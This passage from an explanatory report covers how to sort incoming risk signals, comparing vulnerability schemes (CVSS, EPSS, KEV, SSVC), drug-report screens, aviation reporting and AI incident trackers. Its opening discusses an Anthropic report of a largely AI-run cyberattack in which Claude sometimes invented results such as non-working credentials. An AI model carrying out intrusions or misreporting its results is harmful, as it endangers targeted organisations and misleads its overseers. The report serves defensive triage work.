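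Anthropic's interests were mixed as well. An attack run almost entirely by AI is embarrassing for the company whose model carried it out, but it also advertises what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that Claude sometimes invented results, including login details that did not work. A company that only wanted to impress readers would probably have left this out, so including it makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable.

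An outsider's best quick check on whether the attack happened was to ask one of the targets, or a government agency that had dealt with them. An independent investigator could have tested the 80% to 90% figure by reading the time-stamped logs of a few sessions to see how often a person stepped in. Only Anthropic could provide those logs, but the investigator would have learned more from a few hours with them than from debating the published text.

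Searching one's own systems would have revealed much less about the claim, even with a list of traces. If 30 of 30,000 similar organisations were targets, a typical one had a 0.1% chance of being among them, so finding nothing would be almost equally likely whether the report was true or false. An organisation might still run the search to protect itself, but a clean result would give it almost no reason to disbelieve Anthropic.

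Other AI companies had good reason to act that day. They could search their own logs for accounts that sent similar sequences of requests, and the attackers might well move to another service after Anthropic shut them out. An ordinary company in one of the targeted industries, which included finance and chemicals, could simply watch, and act if traces of the attack were published or a national cybersecurity agency called. An incident tracker could have listed the attack immediately, recorded the 80% to 90% figure as Anthropic's own estimate, and set a date to check whether anyone outside Anthropic had seen the logs.

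## How do established schemes sort cases into act, watch and close?

Most teams don't have time to weigh every claim this carefully. Fields that receive thousands of reports a week save time by agreeing in advance which facts will decide the response. Software security teams consider how bad a flaw could be and whether anyone is exploiting it, drug regulators look for unusual patterns in reports, and aviation relies mostly on experienced readers.

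### Scores, forecasts and lists

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Security teams use three main tools to decide which flaws to fix first.

The oldest scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or action by a user, and how much the attacker could then read, alter or shut down. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical. The score doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

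The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days, using a statistical model trained on flaws that attackers have used before. A team with 1,000 flaws at 2% each should expect attacks on about 20 of them in that time. EPSS doesn't account for how much harm an attack would do, so a flaw gets the same probability on a hospital's server as on one that hosts a test page.

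The third tool is the catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue by set dates. A flaw qualifies if it has an identifier and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. The catalogue therefore contains few false alarms, but flaws are added only after someone has been attacked.

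### The SSVC decision tree

A team still has to combine severity, likelihood and its own circumstances. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), it does this by answering a short series of questions instead of using a formula. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, developed SSVC, and CISA (2022) later published its own version.

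The guide to that version, also from CISA (2022), lists four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle and reassessing it if new information appears. "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" brings in supervisors and calls for a fix sooner than usual, while "Act" brings in the organisation's leaders and calls for a fix as soon as possible. The first two outcomes correspond to watching and the last two to acting, so the tree has no outcome that closes a case.

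The analyst answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The answer is "none", "public proof of concept" (working attack code or a well-known method is available) or "active".
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the affected software?
- How much would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being? This is high if the software is essential to the mission or the harm would be irreversible, such as several deaths. It is low only if both effects are minimal.

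These answers can combine in 36 ways. Eighteen combinations lead to Track, four to Track*, ten to Attend and four to Act. All four that lead to Act require active exploitation.

CVE-2026-26980 is a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets someone without an account read anything in the site's database. Anthropic (2026) lists it among the flaws its models found, with a CVSS score of 9.1, and VulnCheck has recorded attacks on it. Suppose one agency uses Ghost for a staff newsletter and another uses it for emergency health warnings. In both cases, exploitation is active, and an attack is probably easy to automate because it needs no account. The impact is total if the database reveals everything on the system. The outcome is Attend for the newsletter, where the effect on mission and well-being is low, and Act for the health warnings, where it is high.

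Before anyone exploited the flaw, the same answers would have led to Track for the newsletter and Attend for the health warnings. The severity score would have been 9.1 for both agencies, before and after the attacks.

The tree can also save an analyst from investigating details that don't affect the outcome. An analyst who is unsure whether the attacker gains total control can try "partial" instead, and in this case neither agency's outcome changes. The answer would matter only to an agency for which the effect was medium, where it would decide between Attend and Act.

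CISA does not allow "unknown" as an answer. Its analysts instead choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which, according to the guide, requires reliable historical evidence.

Analysts also have to agree on the answers, and some questions are much harder to agree on than others. In CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, six analysts independently assessed nine flaws from the same information. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.81 on exploitation and 0.68 on technical impact, but only 0.15 on mission impact and 0.12 on safety impact. It was 0.30 on the final priority for an organisation using the software. Five of the six analysts had written the scheme, so outsiders might have agreed less. CERT/CC improved the definitions afterwards but did not repeat the experiment.

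The pilot also shows that the tree's priorities can differ widely from CVSS scores. A flaw that let attackers trigger doses from an insulin pump scored only 5.3, but the analysts' most common answers put it ahead of the normal schedule. A flaw in financial software scored 8.8 and stayed on the normal schedule.

Even the question about exploitation has become harder to answer. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake attack code written by AI is now common for prominent flaws, and that many online repositories advertising an attack contain no attack code. Mistaking fake code for real code has a limited effect in CISA's tree, because changing "none" to "public proof of concept" alters the outcome in only four of the 12 possible cases, each time by one step. A false report of active exploitation would be worse, since changing "public proof of concept" to "active" alters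 the outcome in nine of the 12.

### An AI incident in an adapted tree

A team that receives AI signals also needs to close cases, and CERT/CC has a separate decision tree for that. According to its *What is SSVC?*, CERT/CC can decline an incoming report, track it or coordinate a response. It declines reports that are not credible. It also declines reports that are already public or that nobody has sent to the supplier, unless the flaw affects several suppliers, is very useful to attackers and significantly threatens public safety.

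The following tree is an untested illustration that uses parts of both versions. The analyst takes the questions in order and stops as soon as an answer settles the case.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could someone suffer grave harm before the next review, and does the report contain a detail that an analyst can check? | Act | Go to 2 |
| 2. Is the report new, with something to check? | Go to 3 | Close |
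| 3. Has the harm already happened? | Go to 4 | Watch, with a trigger |
| 4. Is the harm serious, or likely to recur for other users? | Act | Close |

In the case of the clinic's letter about its note-taking software, grave harm before the next review seems unlikely, so the analyst goes to the second question. The report is new, and the analyst can compare the note with the recording of the appointment. A doctor refused the patient pain relief, so harm has already happened. Other clinics use the same model, so the fault may well recur, and the analyst classifies the case as "act".

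The email about the stabbing leads to "act" at the first question, because the analyst can look for the messages in the user's account. The router claim leads to "watch" at the third. The invented team made the same choices earlier, but this isn't evidence that the tree works, because its questions were designed with those cases in mind.

The first question is the main difference from CISA's tree, where nothing reaches Act until attackers have used a flaw. That rule makes sense for software, because attackers never use most flaws and routine updates fix many of them. With a planned stabbing, though, waiting for the first confirmed use would mean waiting until someone had been stabbed. Unfortunately, the first and fourth questions both require analysts to judge how bad the harm is, and CERT/CC's analysts agreed least about questions of that kind.

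### A year with 100,000 flaws

These schemes had to sort twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November and that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. The total for 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

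VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4%, or about 1,400 of the 100,000. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not calculate this share. The number of published flaws has grown partly because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, a change that did not increase the number of exploited flaws.

Other counts of exploited flaws give quite different pictures:

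- If VulnCheck's share stayed the same while published flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too.
- Additions to CISA's list rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%, according to figures from Cisco's Talos unit in Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
- Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

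The 1.4% is therefore good enough to establish that few flaws need an emergency response, but not to establish whether the share is changing.

Severity alone is a poor guide when real attacks are rare. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 advisories, of which 85 were critical and one described a flaw that attackers had already exploited. A team that investigated all 85 critical flaws would have found at most one that had been exploited. The extra work may be smaller than it sounds, though, because a single update often fixes many flaws.

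Waiting for evidence of exploitation saves the most work, but it has become riskier. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who quickly turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks, possibly by using AI to compare the software before and after a patch. If attacks begin within days of disclosure, attackers may exploit a flaw rated Track before the next routine update.

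A forecast can fill some of that gap. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that a model flags 80% of the 1,400 flaws that attackers will exploit and 5% of the other 98,600. It would flag 1,120 real cases and 4,930 false alarms, 6,050 in total. Even a good forecast would therefore leave a team with more than four false alarms for every real case.

The surge has also overwhelmed the people who supply the information for these decisions. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every published flaw. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear its backlog (NIST, 2026). At that pace, it could analyse about 42% of the flaws in a year with 100,000.

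Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws: those in CISA's catalogue, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software a presidential order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). All others stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved most of its old backlog into an unscheduled category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

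These rules are quick to apply because none requires judging severity. They also favour software the federal government uses over, for example, a program that only small clinics use. NIST admits that the rules may miss high-impact flaws and lets anyone request an analysis by email. A low-priority flaw is in effect on watch, since an email or a listing in CISA's catalogue can trigger analysis. But it has no review date, so it is effectively closed unless someone writes in or detects an attack.

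A backlog remains after flaws are reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed, so about 4% of the reported flaws were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher figure for the same date, 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. Cornelißen explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger.

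Severity labels gave the maintainers little help in choosing among reports. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The two figures may not cover the same flaws, because maintainers rate only some of them. But a label that applies to nine in ten reports barely narrows the choice. The maintainers of curl adopted a simpler method in October, when they stopped accepting low and medium severity reports in private and asked people to post them publicly.

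### Unusual patterns in drug reports

A single report that someone felt dizzy after taking a pill is weak evidence that the pill caused it, because people feel dizzy for many reasons. Drug regulators therefore look for drugs whose reports mention a particular reaction unusually often.

The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports on one drug that mention the reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. Under a common screen, a combination of drug and reaction deserves a closer look if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the reaction were equally common in both groups of reports. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in 20.

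In an invented example, a regulator has 10,000 reports about AI systems, and 400 of them concern one system. Of those 400, 20 are reports that the system encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. Of the 9,600 reports on all other systems, 100 mention the same harm.

| | Mention the harm | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other systems | 100 | 9,500 | 9,600 |

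The shares are 5% (20/400) and about 1.04% (100/9,600), a ratio of 4.8. Chi-squared is about 51, or 47 with a standard correction for small counts, so the system easily passes the screen.

A ratio of 4.8 does not mean that the system is 4.8 times as dangerous, because the regulator knows how many people complained but not how many used each system. If this system has 40 million users and the others have 20 million in total, there is one report of the harm per two million users of this system and one per 200,000 users of the others, so this system's reporting rate is a tenth of theirs.

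The ratio is also easy to distort. Suppose 15 of the 20 people reported the harm only because they had read a news story about it. Without them, the share would be 5 out of 385 and the ratio about 1.2. Or suppose a billing fault brings in 3,600 unrelated complaints about the same system. The share falls to 20 out of 4,000 and the ratio to 0.48, although the medical advice has not changed.

A high ratio is a reason to investigate, and the first step is to read the 20 reports. In 2001, Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis applied the screen to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, and 481 combinations passed. About 70% were known side effects, and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness. The remaining 17%, about 80 combinations, needed further evaluation, which is a manageable amount of work. The known side effects also give some reassurance that the screen detects real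 ones.

The screen cannot detect a harm with only one or two reports. European regulators partly solve this with a list of serious reactions that drugs often cause, such as liver failure. Reviewers examine reports of these reactions even if the statistics are unremarkable. An AI regulator could do the same for reports that an AI system helped someone with a pathogen.

### Aviation's expert readers

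In aviation, people sort safety reports without a formula. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. The aviation regulator encourages these reports by normally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

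NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Two analysts screen each report within a few working days, and many of the system's analysts are retired pilots or controllers. They combine accounts of the same event and decide which reports need detailed analysis. If a hazard such as a confusing runway sign looks urgent, they alert someone who can fix it. They can send an alert on fairly thin evidence because NASA has no power to order the repair.

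A small staff can manage this because the first reading is short. If two analysts each spend five minutes on every report, 400 reports a working day take about 67 hours, the work of eight or nine people. An AI company with 1,000 written reports a week would need about four people to use the same method, but it would be unworkable for millions of automatically flagged conversations.

An expert reader can recognise a serious hazard from one account, which the drug screen cannot do. But nobody can write down exactly what the reader is looking for, so the method depends on hiring people who know the work. Flying changes slowly enough that a retired pilot's experience stays useful, but experience with AI models goes out of date faster. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard does not show how often it occurs.

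### Scoring the failures of AI agents

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices often use failure mode and effects analysis, listing the ways a system can fail and scoring each one. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It proposes assessing each failure by severity, probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system it affects and for how long. Of the four severity levels, the top two require a human, the third gets periodic sampling, and software handles the fourth.

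The experiment tested only the severity part. An AI agent with known defects processed invented audit documents in 220 runs, and automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings. The triage rules sent 243 of these to people and the other 10,210, about 98%, to automatic tracking.

That reduction is less useful than it sounds. Only 23 of the 243 findings concerned the agent. The other 220 arose because the simulator counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system as missing documents. The severity levels also depended largely on which monitor had raised the finding, so the rules mostly sent some monitors' output to people and the rest to storage. Boston and colleagues did not measure whether the 23 deserved attention or whether the 10,210 included anything serious.

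The researchers had also planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents. The monitors produced the same pattern of findings with and without these errors, because the agent was treating every document as an invoice and the 10,057 findings from that fault obscured everything else. An analyst who read a handful of those findings could have found the common cause, and fixing it would have removed almost the whole queue. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that teams should fix such defects before they expect monitors to catch subtler errors, and the experiment supports this advice better than it supports the scoring.

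### Should a team multiply risk scores?

Traditional failure analysis scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. Each score only gives an order (a 4 is worse than a 3), so the product doesn't measure expected harm the way p × h does in the threshold rule, where p and h are actual quantities.

Suppose a scheme multiplies severity by probability, each rated from 1 to 5, and each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase. A catastrophe with severity 5 and probability 1 scores 5. A minor fault with severity 2 and probability 3 scores 6, so it goes first, although its expected harm is a tenth as large. A fault rated 3 on both scales scores 9, almost twice as much as the catastrophe, although the two have the same expected harm.

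Adding the scores would solve this particular problem. The catastrophe and the middling fault would both get 6 and the minor one 5, which is the correct order, because adding steps on a tenfold scale is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. But few teams define their steps so precisely. If one analyst treats a "4" for severity as three times as bad as a "3" and another treats it as 50 times as bad, the total will be unreliable however the scores are combined.

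The best defence of multiplied scores is that the alternative is often no method at all. Scoring takes a minute and makes the analyst consider probability as well as severity. It also separates the obvious cases well enough, since a failure that scores high on every factor will rank at the top under almost any formula. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that simple sums of a few relevant factors often predict outcomes better than experts' overall impressions. His result supports using crude scores, though it favours adding the factors over multiplying them.

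A table usually offers the same benefits with fewer surprises. MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard from which Boston and colleagues take their severity levels, assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard never falls below "medium" unless engineers eliminate it. SSVC works in a similar way. Someone has to decide how to treat each combination, but they can do it in advance, without pressure, and critics can point to the specific row they think is wrong.

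### What carries over to AI

The methods that depend least on counting are the easiest to borrow because they don't require years of data. An AI team can agree on a decision table before the next urgent report arrives, have two people read each written report, and keep a short list of harms for which one credible report is enough.

Counting requires a stable unit, which AI signals often lack. A drug is the same compound in every packet, and a CVE identifier refers to a particular flaw. But an AI company can change its model overnight, and the same model may run in dozens of products. Suppose the 20 reports about prescribed medicine concern ten products built on one model, with two reports each. None of the products reaches the minimum of three cases, so the screen flags none of them. Grouping the reports by model would reveal the pattern but could hide a fault that affects only one product,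 so the team would have to count by both product and model.

Software flaws are hard to count when AI finds them in bulk, even though each has a location in a file. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, partly because many of the flaws Anthropic had reported turned out to be duplicates of its own findings. Complaints about a chatbot's behavior have no such location, so two reports that it "manipulated" someone may describe the same fault or unrelated ones.

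AI triage teams also lack a record of outcomes. EPSS can estimate probabilities because defenders have recorded which flaws attackers exploited, and Evans and colleagues could check their screen against side effects that doctors already knew about. An AI team that closes a misuse claim rarely learns whether the user later hurt anyone, and AI incident databases mostly contain harms that came to light, not the false alarms that a forecast would also need. The lack of outcome records also makes CISA's practice of replacing "unknown" with an assumption from past events risky, because with a new capability, "no evidence of misuse" may only mean that nobody has searched the logs.

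A team can start building such a record by noting the model version, product and type of harm for every signal, then rechecking a sample of cases after three months. A year of this might yield usable base rates for common complaints, but it will yield almost nothing for the rarest and most serious harms. For those, the team will still have to rely on a decision table and the judgement of the people who wrote it.

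## What have AI incident trackers learned about sorting reports?

A handful of public incident trackers are the closest thing AI has to a shared record of outcomes. Like triage teams, their editors must decide whether a report describes a real event, whether that event is already on file, and how serious it was. They do not decide how urgently anyone should respond.

### Four trackers

The AI Incident Database relies on people at almost every step. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 4,932 submissions from 123 named contributors and another 934 from anonymous ones. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors send in stories they happen to read. Editors then apply an inclusion test, which Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out as five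 questions:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Did it involve an identifiable AI system?
- Did that system help cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editors' third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A leak of staff data from a company's AI programme fails this test if ordinary access controls were at fault. Editors record a hazard that has not yet led to an event as an "issue", a separate kind of record, and they usually leave out chatbot outages altogether.

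Before creating a record, the editor checks whether the event already has one. The editor adds later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about the same event to the existing record. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest which record a new report belongs to. Editors may use AI tools, but Atherton and McGregor tell them to open the source and check any quotation, date or link that a tool supplies.

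The OECD uses software for nearly all of its sorting. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and about 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model assigns a severity and compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file to decide whether to merge them. The same page gives the yield as about ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

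The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database. It draws mainly on news and trade media, and editors review public submissions, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which collects no reports of its own, uses a language model to classify some 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity, as MIT's *How is AI harming us?* explains.

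Human editing is much slower. The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when it was described in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). It held 1,597 on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), so its editors have added a little more than one incident a day. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked it.

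### One false medical record

The clinic's letter in the invented queue resembles a real case. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that software transcribing a patient's urology appointment had made up a claim that she took illegal drugs. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1695 on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The table shows how each tracker's rules apply to it, and to an invented version where the doctor deletes the claim before anyone relies on it.

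| Tracker | As reported | If the doctor had deleted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Near harm (counted as an incident), issue or no record |
| OECD monitor | Incident if the distress counts as harm to health or the entry breached her legal rights, otherwise probably a hazard | Probably a hazard |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Incident, if the error became public |
| MIT tracker | Follows the AI Incident Database and adds severity ratings | The same |

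AIAAIC would give both versions the same label because its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes public events that only potentially cause harm. The decision is hardest for the AI Incident Database's editors, who count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not qualify. But their definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows. If the doctor's job is to approve every note, she is arguably part of the system, so two careful editors could classify the same event differently.

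### Where one incident ends and the next begins

Some harms have no clear start or end. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process. The harm continued long after the accusations, because many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family.

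The database's current rules settle such cases by convention. Editors use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, otherwise the date of the first known harm, and so on down to the publication date of the first source. A disinformation campaign can have one record for the whole operation and another for a single video with its own victim and consequences. The separate record makes the video easier to find, but anyone who adds up the records will count it twice.

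Repeated failures are harder to sort, because a popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people. Editors can label a new event a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm, but press reports often lack the technical detail needed to judge this. Paeth and colleagues found this problem with car crashes, where investigators may group a dozen accidents without separating their causes.

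Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The two matching records from 2024 each described one person's death. The 12 from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all from two records, one about OpenAI's figures for its users and the other about a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

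The OECD's monitor had the opposite problem, with many entries for few events. It had eight matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about the topic, which left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The entries multiply partly because the software gathers articles about an event for only four days, so an article about a lawsuit six months later is likely to become a new entry. A triage team can avoid both problems by recording events and people affected in separate fields, and by leaving the people field blank when nobody knows the number.

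### Allegations that nobody can check

Editors who work from news stories rarely see a company's logs. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the editor from those that are unattainable for anyone, for instance because the logs no longer exist. It is also often impossible to find out whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

The AI Incident Database publishes unconfirmed claims as allegations. Titles use words such as "reportedly" unless a court or regulator has made a finding or the company has admitted the event. A settlement without an admission doesn't change the wording. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors revise, reclassify or remove the record. One classification scheme that the database hosts also marks each technical detail as "known" or "potential", which a triage team could easily copy.

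The OECD does not independently verify the articles it uses. Choosing the most common label among the articles also has a weakness, because ten outlets repeating one agency's story can outnumber the only reporter who investigated it.

A tracker only has to describe an allegation fairly, so careful wording is enough. A company that receives the same allegation may have logs to check it against, so the lack of proof is a poor reason not to investigate.

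### How well raters agree

People agree fairly well on the kind of harm that occurred but less well on how it happened or how bad it was. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, a sample of 150 was coded independently. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the system failed and for flags marking the worst cases. CERT/CC's analysts also had trouble agreeing on the safety impact of software flaws.

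Even naming the company responsible can be difficult. Chincholikar and Chawla asked a second person to match 80 incidents to US-listed companies without seeing the first person's answers. The two agreed on all 53 incidents that had one candidate among the listed companies, but on only 13 of the 27 that had several.

Software can apply the same instructions to every record and still rate some incorrectly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared language models with one researcher on whether 100 incidents involved excessive trust in AI. The models' ratings matched the researcher's for 78% of the incidents. Both identified excessive trust in 37% of incidents, so random ratings at that rate would have matched about 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance as Fleiss' kappa does, was 0.53. The paper also describes a sample in which the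 models had identified excessive trust in half the incidents, which conflicts with the 37% in its results.

The evidence on severity is thinner. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. The model rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, which makes 30 ratings per incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) counts 44,940 ratings in one version of the data. One person spending a minute on each would need about 19 working weeks to check them.

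MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the model with a consensus of human experts on ten incidents. Even if the model matched the consensus on all ten, its true agreement rate could be as low as 74%. MIT also reports that the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is less reassuring for severity, where experts may not agree much. The ratings are good enough for picking out a few dozen records for someone to read, but not for closing a case because the model gave it a 2.

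The source text also limits how well any rater can sort reports. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 6,639 incidents. Its measurements were weaker for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which read like news stories, than for the rest, which came from technical security advisories.

Sidhu and colleagues found that no classification scheme had been applied to the whole AI Incident Database. As of 2024, human annotators had applied one scheme to 214 of its roughly 750 incidents and another to 188. MIT has now classified 1,600 incidents, apparently nearly the whole database, but only by using software. Several partly applied schemes can still be useful, since some describe causes and others describe harms. They are much less useful for identifying trends, because the quarter of incidents that annotators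 chose may not be typical.

### What never arrives

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident has to pass through to reach a tracker. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, create a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The tracker then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the tracker's definition of an incident. If 70% of incidents passed each stage (an invented figure), the tracker would record about 12% of all incidents.

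Trackers miss some kinds of incidents more than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can spread online within hours and is likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, although it could harm far more people. Developers cannot fill all the gaps. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers of open-weight models, which others can download and run, have difficulty observing what goes wrong.

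A study by Chincholikar and Chawla suggests that companies' reports to investors are a poor alternative to the press as a source on AI incidents. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months. The companies specifically identified four of the incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, they mentioned a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For 278, they only discussed the same technology or type of harm in general terms, and for 22 the search found nothing related.

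Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had large financial effects or formal legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million in connection with its self-driving unit, Cruise.

The search may have missed some disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a substantive disclosure and found no misses, but only 20 of these came from the group of 278, so the miss rate in that group could be as high as about 14%. Even at that rate, companies would have left out roughly 85% of the 307 incidents.

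The study shows that a tracker would learn very little from these filings that it could not get from the news. It is not evidence that companies broke the law, because US securities rules mainly concern what matters to investors, and more than half the incidents involved Alphabet or Meta, for which even a serious harm to one person may be financially trivial. The study also does not show how many incidents stay secret, because it started with ones that were already public.

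### Why a rising count need not mean rising risk

As with drug reports, a count of AI incidents can rise because of wider use or more reporting, not only because of greater danger. The self-harm example separates these causes as far as public data allow:

| Mengesha and colleagues' figures | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Estimated US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
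| Estimated number in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share in which it responded badly | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

On these estimates, the total number of bad responses rose even though each conversation became safer. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. A regulator may care more about the total, while a company comparing two versions of its model would care more about the share of bad responses.

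These estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and take the rates of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, so the totals in the millions are probably too high. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

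The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is no better as a measure of risk, since a busy month of product launches would lower it without making anyone safer. Editing also affects the totals, since merging two names for the same company can raise its incident count without any new incidents.

### What a tracker is still good for

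A single well-documented record can show that something is possible, which is often what an analyst needs to know. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a former police officer in California who had reportedly used licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The Kansas lieutenant who followed his estranged wife had used the same company's system. Two cases don't show how many officers do this, but they give any police force with such a system good reason to check its search logs.

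Finding no precedent is weaker evidence. If a tracker captures 12% of incidents, as in the invented example above, it has an 88% chance of missing a harm that has happened once. If the harm has happened 20 times, the chance of missing every case falls to about 8%, assuming each case is equally likely to be recorded. An empty search therefore gives some reassurance about common harms that the press would cover, but almost none about rare ones.

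Trackers can also help a team decide what to look for before it has any reports of its own. Paeth and colleagues describe a feature of the AI Incident Database that retrieves past incidents by what a system was for, how it worked and how it failed. A hospital about to buy transcription software could use it to list errors to test for.

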